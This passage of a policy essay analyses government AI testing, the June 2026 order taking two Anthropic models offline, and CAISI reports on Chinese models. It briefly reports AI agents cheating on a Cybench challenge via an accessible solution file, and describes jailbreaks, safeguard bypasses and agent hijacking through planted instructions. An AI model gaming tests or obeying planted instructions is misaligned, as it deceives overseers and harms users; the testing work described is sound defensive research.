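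OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the American and British institutes on September 12, 2025. OpenAI said it had fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. The center's staff had learned how the product worked through early access, but they tested it for these flaws after its release, so OpenAI benefited from the testing without delaying the launch.

The British work was broader. From May 2025, testers from the AI Security Institute looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained the programs that detect dangerous requests. It launched ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, while the testing continued. The British testers thought the protections had become substantially stronger.

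Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of the company's defense against jailbreaks, including before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after launch, and Anthropic patched some of them. After one discovery, it rebuilt part of the defense because a patch would have fixed only one example of a wider problem. At critical times, its staff were in touch with the testers every day.

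These accounts have limits. Both companies wanted good relations with the two governments and had little to gain from announcing that a test had been useless. The accounts list benefits but not staff hours. Anthropic does not say which institute found which weakness, and NIST described the work as a partnership with the British, so the American center cannot take credit for all the findings.

The number of flaws also overstates the harm that the testers prevented. The testers saw confidential details of the companies' defenses, and the AI Security Institute acknowledges in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that the work required this access. OpenAI points out that criminals without it would have had much more trouble finding some of the flaws. Still, the companies made specific changes to their products after hearing from the testers, which is better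 evidence of the testing's value than general praise.

The center found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI described as new, even though OpenAI had other outside testers in 2025 and ran more than 5,000 hours of tests on its biological safeguards in three separate campaigns. A private company might have found what the government teams found, but the teams were at least a useful addition. Anthropic makes a reasonable case for having several kinds of testers, because public bug bounties bring in many different discoveries and a specialist team can spend weeks on one difficult problem.

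The evidence from 2026 is thinner. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical ability "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But he did not publicly list the changes, and he had good reason to be polite to officials who had just supported his launch.

OpenAI's system card is more useful because it reports failures. In every round of tests on GPT-5.6, the British institute found ways around the safeguards against hacking, and these worked for many different requests. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it heard about before launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar problems.

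If testers find flaws every time they look, a model never reaches a point where it is clearly ready for release. A 60-day review of GPT-5.6 would probably have found more flaws than a 30-day review, and a 90-day review still more. Officials have to decide when finding another flaw is no longer worth delaying the release. They can also keep testing after launch while the developer fixes problems as they appear. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that ongoing work with testers could produce more than a single evaluation before release. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent support that conclusion, though it may also suit a company that wants to launch quickly.

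Testing after release is a poor substitute for testing before it when the first serious misuse could be a disaster. It also comes too late for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. For closed models and ordinary security flaws, though, a short review before launch and steady testing afterward would probably preserve most of the benefit with much less delay.

Stricter safeguards can also make a product worse. OpenAI reports that its protections against hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those in earlier models, but admits that they get in the way of some innocent users. The company reduced this problem in biology, where the share of harmless advanced requests that the model answered in one evaluation rose from about 92 percent with GPT-5.5 to 99 percent with Sol, though Sol was slightly worse at refusing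 dangerous ones. A tester that measured only dangerous answers would miss how often a model refuses harmless requests, and might push developers to block too much.

### China and the European Union

Since August 2023, China, unlike the United States, has required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Chinese developers have still built some of the world's best models, which counts against the idea that any compulsory step before launch will cripple an AI industry.

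China's assessments provide only limited evidence of what a 30-day American test would cost developers. They cover political content as well as security, while the American center tests for hacking and weapons risks. China's rules apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research that isn't, so a developer can keep training while it waits. American export controls also limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. A Chinese model's release date therefore doesn't show how much delay the assessment caused, because a chip shortage may have slowed the developer, or talented engineers may have made up for the time spent on paperwork.

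Critics of regulation point to Europe, where several American AI products arrived later than in the United States. Google's Bard chatbot reached the European Union in July 2023, nearly four months after its American launch. The delay was about five months for Apple's main AI features on iPhones and about a year and a half for Meta's AI assistant.

None of these delays came from a government test of whether the product could help someone build a weapon. Google faced questions from the Irish privacy regulator, Apple blamed a European competition law, and Meta had a dispute with regulators over training on its users' posts. All three products arrived before August 2025, when the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but not to wait for official approval before release. Levi and colleagues add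 that European and British privacy authorities may expect a company to consult them before launching a risky system, which could cause a delay even in a country with no AI testing.

In the European cases, American companies lost European customers for a while, and Europeans had to wait to use the products. The delays did little to the American technical lead, because the companies had already built the products and were selling them at home.

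A better comparison would follow American models through the same review. For each one, the government could record and publish four dates: when the developer was otherwise ready to launch, when officials received the model, when they returned their results, and when the public got access to the model. These dates would not help anyone attack a model. After a dozen releases, they would show whether federal testing usually delays launches by a few days or several weeks.

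## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release, and the company switched both off for every customer. Some supporters of federal testing think a proper procedure would have prevented this. Opponents see it as the predictable result of giving the government any say over releases.

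The two products shared the same underlying model. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, mainly for defending software and computer networks. Fable 5 was for general sale and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this affected under 5 percent of sessions.

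### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon got Fable 5 to do some security work that the classifiers should have blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a White House call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those made by Anthropic's rivals.

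Officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, a source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to the models to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realized that the models would have to come down and called Lutnick back, Lutnick said that was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

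Accounts of the hours before the letter conflict. David Sacks, who was still advising the administration, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had received no details and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly right. Security experts expected a repair to take weeks, so Anthropic could not have finished one in the 90 minutes it had, but it also kept selling the model instead of withdrawing it.

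### The legal instrument

Under export law's "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department usually adds controls by publishing a rule, but it can send one company an "is informed" letter that immediately imposes a license requirement. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

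Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

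The order's legal weak point is that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought the department lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence also applies only to particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign national.

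*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might have been trying to control. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. They fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect its foreign staff and hardly any customers. The second is dangerous output, such as instructions for an attack, which could count as technology needed to use a controlled hacking tool. The third and broadest is any use of the model. The department could justify a ban that wide only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, which was the point in dispute.

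Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". No court settled the matter, because the one customer known to have sued dropped its case when access returned.

### How serious the flaw was

The government was concerned that if Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards, a foreign intelligence service might too. Anthropic had said that the hacking skills of its Mythos models were too dangerous for general sale. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that easily bypassed safeguards would create risks large enough that the government would intervene if any other technology posed them.

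This argument depends on what the bypass allowed the model to do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

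Anthropic had a stake in that result, but outsiders supported it. The company gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised on international export controls. She concluded that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do the ordinary defensive work of finding, fixing and testing flaws. Dozens of other specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

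Officials had the NSA look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", Politico reported in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, but they have not published it. The government also reportedly suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the same bypass, though Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this particular flaw.

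Anthropic also argued more generally that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agreed that nobody can fully fix such flaws. Officials could answer that they meant a narrower standard, which would apply only to bypasses in models as capable as Mythos. One told Axios that no other company's model had reached that level. The narrower standard would have spared most models in June, but fewer as competitors caught up. Officials did not apply the broader standard to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 went on general sale even though British testers had found bypasses in it.

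### What the government's testers did

Anthropic had a voluntary agreement with the government's testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before launch.

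The statement does not name the center. However, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, cites people close to the matter who said that Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before release. The center is the department's AI testing unit, so it was very probably one of those agencies. "Approved" may be too strong, because the center has no power to approve a model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios only that the government knew the release date and did not object.

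Nothing public suggests that the center's findings prompted the order. The warning came from Amazon, and the NSA reviewed it. The British institute had come closer to anticipating the problem. Anthropic disclosed at launch that, in a short period of testing, the institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

The center had more influence on how the dispute ended. Its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was at the G7 summit in France. The US official told Axios that Anthropic sent engineers and expected its first changes to be enough, but the center and the NSA judged that they were not and asked for more. Anthropic gave a more flattering account, writing that the center had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts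 are compatible, since a safeguard can be very strong overall and still have one gap that needs closing. Without the center's report, outsiders can't tell what its staff concluded.

### How access returned

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | On general sale | Selected partners |
| June 12 | Offline | Offline |
| June 26 | Offline | Approved for more than 100 US companies and agencies |
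| July 1 | Available worldwide | Back for a set of US organizations, with other partners to follow |

Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and repair security risks, and to help with standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

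Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. If Moussouris was right about the flaw, the classifier made the product somewhat worse for customers and added very little security.

### Costs to customers, cloud providers and foreign buyers

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, less than the 30 days Executive Order 14409 allows for a review. But withdrawing a model from sale does more damage per day than delaying its launch, because some customers have already built it into their work.

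Subscribers had the clearest loss. Anthropic had promised them 14 days of Fable 5 at no extra charge, from June 9 to June 22, and they got less than four. When the model came back, Anthropic included it in their subscriptions for another week, for up to half of their usage limit. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could keep working with a weaker one.

One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* quotes its complaint that each day of the ban sidelined its engineers and eroded its "ability to survive". That seems exaggerated, since Legion can't have used Fable 5 for more than about three days before losing it. Its better point was that it had employees in Canada, so some of its staff could have lost access even if Anthropic had been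 able to check nationalities.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. All three lost Fable 5 and got it back slightly later than Anthropic's direct customers did. None has published an estimate of lost sales. Amazon's own warning had led to the model's removal from its catalog. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that investors now had to consider whether officials might turn its models off again.

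The documented damage abroad is mostly to confidence. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it, and politicians in France and Britain renewed calls for AI that their own countries control. As of July 3, it was still unclear when allied countries would regain access to all of Anthropic's models.

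The order also undercut the administration's export program, which packages American chips, models and software for allied governments. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said the order showed that officials no longer cared about the program's strategy. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the order might be a one-off and that joining the program still made sense. Early coverage quotes many worried people but names no foreign customer that canceled a contract. The order could plausibly hurt exports, but nobody has yet measured the effect, and a government choosing an AI supplier may take years to react to a two-week outage.

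### How the industry responded

The leading developers became more cooperative with the government in the short run, although Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, predicted that developers would become less open with it. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for government tests, and staff to work beside the testers. OpenAI accepted a limited release of GPT-5.6 but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

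Murphy's prediction may apply better to security researchers. Amazon's staff reported a flaw to the developer, as researchers are supposed to, and within days the product was offline. One Amazon engineer said colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". Researchers who find flaws in the future may be more cautious about whom they tell.

Anthropic also began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four criteria:

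- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's bypass would score low on the first of Anthropic's criteria if weaker models could match the result. It might score high on the last, since Fox Business reported that five other companies had also found a workaround. Anthropic wrote the criteria after the dispute and presumably knew how its own case would score, which is a good reason for the government to help write the final version.

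Customers had to prepare as well. Hoefer advised companies to plan for losing part of their AI system to a sudden federal decision. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to be able to check users' nationality. The ban lasted less than three weeks, but the checks it prompted would be a lasting expense for a company with thousands of employees.

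### Criticism from supporters and opponents of regulation

People who want more oversight disliked the order almost as much as people who want less. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some restrictions on exporting the models might be justified, but he objected to the lack of clear rules and doubted that national security was the real motive. Toner thought export controls were badly suited to the job because they cut off allies just when they were supposed to be using the models for defense. Anthropic objected that officials had followed no transparent process set out in law.

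In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the White House needs the power to take a model offline and should get some deference in an emergency. He also thought Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 when asked. But after reading Moussouris's assessment, he concluded there had been no jailbreak.

Critics of regulation focused on competition. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said that holding back technology would leave the United States behind while criminals ignored the rules. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association saw a risk of the government "picking winners and losers". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* notes that in May 2025 the Commerce Department promised to rescind a Biden-era export rule on AI because it "would have stifled American innovation".

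### Whether published criteria would have prevented the order

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a flaw must be to justify taking a model off the market, and no document defined that threshold. Fable 5 came out a week after Executive Order 14409 was issued, and officials had until August to design the order's review. The dispute ended when engineers and government testers worked on the safeguards together. This suggests that if Anthropic and the government had agreed in May on a standard and a time limit for repairs, Anthropic could have fixed the flaw while the model stayed on sale.

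Fable 5 had already been through government testing, but that did not keep it from being taken offline. The test results did not bind any official. More testing before launch might not have found Amazon's technique either, since people keep discovering new techniques after a model is released.

Officials also had concerns that a safeguards test could not have resolved. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown them a list of 111 organizations due to receive Mythos, then disclosed that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when asked, but the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security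 systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

So published criteria would have helped only if they restrained the government as well as the developer. They would have had to cover customer eligibility and flaws found after release, and to require officials to give written reasons and allow reasonable time for repairs. Congress could impose those duties on a cabinet secretary, but a voluntary agreement with the center can't.

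### Whether a government role in releases led to it

Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing. Yet officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be its first test case, according to Fox Business, and they complained afterward that the company had not met the expectations they set before the launch. One official said any future Mythos-level model would have to go through the administration. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. These facts are good evidence for the warning that voluntary review would turn into a requirement to get permission.

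These events are weaker evidence against testing. The center's agreement with Anthropic did not delay Fable 5's launch, and a private company raised the alarm. Closing the center would not have reduced Lutnick's powers under export law, but it would have left fewer people able to tell him when a repair was good enough.

In June, senior officials seem to have begun to feel responsible for what a released model might do. Executive Order 14409 probably encouraged this, but so did the models' growing ability to hack, which would have worried the Treasury and the NSA under any policy.

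### The feud between Anthropic and the administration

Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled it a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. Anthropic was challenging the label in court when Lutnick's letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the shutdown by writing that every passing day proved he was right to throw the company out.

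Sacks denied any connection, and some facts support him. Bessent, who took Amazon's warning seriously, had earlier helped repair relations with Anthropic. US officials and company executives also said that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models. But officials took no action against OpenAI's models, even though Anthropic and outside experts said those models could do the same things. The administration's only public explanation is that OpenAI's models were less capable.

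OpenAI's experience two weeks later is the best available comparison. OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House, but officials still asked it before the general launch to hold back GPT-5.6, and the wait lasted 13 days. Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline after its launch and lost 19 days. The feud probably explains more about how officials treated Anthropic than about why they intervened. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused.

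## Whether publishing test results helps American companies

Outsiders still do not know exactly what the government's testing center concluded about Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026. They know far more about its opinion of Chinese models, because it began publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models in September 2025, when it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

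Until then, the government had relied heavily on what Chinese developers wrote about themselves. Tim Fist complained in 2025 testimony to the House science committee that the government's first reaction to DeepSeek drew only on the company's own analysis of what its models could do. American businesses choosing a model had the same problem, and they were less likely to be able to hire people who could check the developers' claims.

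### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told the center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. For the first report, its staff ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

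The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. They also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow the planted instructions.

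Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That made it easy for critics to dismiss the report as advertising. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called it "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford, who builds open models with few restrictions, had three main objections:

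- Nobody outside the government could reproduce the results of the center's private benchmarks.
- The report blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded model, which sends nothing.
- It left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak.

The first objection is sound. The second is right about privacy, but a model that follows an attacker's hidden instructions will do so on any server, including one in the United States. The third doesn't account for gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that was in the tests, although a single such model allows only a limited comparison.

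In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, using GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss for comparison. Kimi was far behind GPT-5 in hacking, solving 40 percent of the challenges in the Cybench benchmark to GPT-5's 73.5 percent. There was hardly any gap in mathematics, and Kimi did slightly better on one set of competition problems. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points when the testers asked in Chinese, but 7 percent when they asked in English. A company serving American customers could reasonably care about the hacking result and ignore the one on talking points.

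### How the center arrived at eight months

The center's best-known number comes from its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. The center used nine benchmarks in five fields and compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. These are some of the scores:

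| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine such different scores, the staff adapted item response theory, a method for scoring exams whose questions vary in difficulty. Each model gets an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. The staff estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

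The center reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as good. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. The staff also plotted the models by release date, drew one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, and measured the time gap between the lines. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

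The weighting gave each of the five fields an equal share, split equally among the benchmarks in that field. Among the nine tests that V4 Pro took, hacking and abstract reasoning had one each, so each of those tests carried a fifth of the weight. PortBench, one of two software tests, carried a tenth. Half the weight therefore rested on the three tests where V4 Pro did worst. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, trace the large difference in ability scores to the same three tests. They also note that the center ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated its results on the rest.

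A different, equally defensible choice of weights would have produced a different number of months, but this does not mean the center rigged the result. It had committed to the benchmarks in advance, and DeepSeek's favorable figures came from tests DeepSeek had picked.

Brand and Lambert also criticize the center for giving every model the same simple tools and a fixed budget, while programmers use models inside elaborate coding products that developers have trained them for. Better tools could help either side, so this criticism makes the estimate less certain but doesn't show that it is too high. The two writers themselves disagree about which direction the estimate is off, as Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

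Other estimates range from half the center's figure to slightly above it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, which would inflate their models' scores. The private gap could be too large, because testers often rent open models from hosting companies that may run them badly. The center avoided that problem by running V4 Pro itself on rented hardware and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

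These differences affect the argument about delay because a 30-day wait before release is a quarter of a four-month lead but only a tenth of a ten-month one.

The center's estimate has limits whichever weights it uses. It covered only publicly released models, so it left out Anthropic's Mythos Preview and probably understated how far ahead American laboratories were. It also gives the age of the American models that V4 Pro matched, not the time DeepSeek would need to match the newest ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that no single number can show which abilities differ. A company would lose little by choosing V4 Pro for help with mathematics but might lose a lot by choosing it to defend a network.

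The eight-month figure also doesn't account for price. The center found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. In September 2025 the center had found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, so a buyer who read both reports would have learned that the American price advantage had largely disappeared. That information was useful to American companies buying AI, though unwelcome to the American companies selling it.

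### GLM-5.2

The center's next full assessment covered GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 38 percent for Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview.

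The change from eight months to six may come partly from the choice of tests, so it does not prove that China was catching up. The July report lists no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly.

The hacking scores also overstate what ordinary customers can do with the American models. The center tested the models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get them switched on. A security team may find that the American model with the higher score refuses the job, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's models attacked it.

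The report's security findings are more favorable to Z.ai than Hartford might have expected. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it resisted new ones longer than other open models did, though not as long as closed American models. The testers also used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics; without it, the model's scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. But the model's safeguards were weaker. GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an attack in ten ExploitBench tasks, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The center added that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

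### Whether buyers acted on the reports

Buyers have few other sources on the safety of Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch.

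The center's findings reached the trade press. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* presented the first DeepSeek report as a warning to companies adopting the models. But no public example has turned up of a company changing its mind because of one of these reports.

The download figures do not show whether publishing test results helps American companies. Downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000 percent between January 2025 and the first report, but there is no comparable count for the months after it. Kimi K2 Thinking got only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had, but the center published nothing about Kimi K2 Thinking until after that month.

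Price seems to influence buyers more than published test results do. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models. A careful reader of the center's reports would do roughly the same, but general worries about China could also have led DoorDash to this decision.

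The reports may matter more from now on. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, while newer models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. A warning about a model that few businesses depend on will not change many purchases. By the summer of 2026, many companies could realistically choose between American and Chinese models, and that summer the government began to restrict what the center published.

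The center could study its own influence, since its mandate includes studying how foreign AI spreads. It could start by comparing download counts from the weeks before and after each report. Interviews with a few dozen companies that buy AI would be better evidence, because a downloaded model may never be used.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which rests on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center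 would keep testing and share its findings inside the government. Some officials disliked the arrangement because they thought the order gave another group work the center was already doing.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on June 26. He supported the larger role that the order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and wanted the agency and the center to work together. But he argued that published findings help later researchers and strengthen the American companies that build models and benchmarks. He also credited the center's work on DeepSeek with helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He asked only that officials let the center publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow some findings to stay secret.

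The center's technical work gives good support to Budd's argument about researchers. In one article, CAISI described how AI agents cheat on tests and admitted that some had found a solution to a Cybench challenge in a file its staff had left accessible. Any company running Cybench could then check its files for the same mistake. CAISI also released its improvements to AgentDojo, a set of tests for agent hijacking, as free software, which saves developers who use them the cost of building their own. Budd's claim about businesses avoiding Chinese models is plausible, but he gave no example.

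The halt was narrower than the first reports suggested. The center finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026), more than five weeks after news of the instruction. On July 23 it published an assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, done jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute.

Officials have not released the instruction, so its scope is uncertain. It probably covered the center's reviews of American models but not Chinese ones, which would fit the Action Plan's direction to publish on Chinese models. Officials may also have approved the two July reports as exceptions. Either way, they did not forbid all discussion of American models, because the GLM-5.2 report includes hacking scores for Mythos Preview, the model at the center of the security concern.

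The public also may have lost less from the halt than it seems, because the center already published little about American models. Few of its earlier evaluations had led to a public report on one, and its two full reports on unreleased models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, date from 2024.

Publishing results only on Chinese models gives foreign customers reason to doubt them. A bank in Brazil might suspect a sales pitch if it sees an American agency criticize Chinese products and say little about American ones, especially when the agency belongs to a department that promotes exports. The center's reports would be more credible abroad if it also published the faults it found in GPT-5.6 or Fable 5. American developers would have to accept some bad publicity, but foreign customers could then believe the center's praise.

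### Rules that outsiders cannot read

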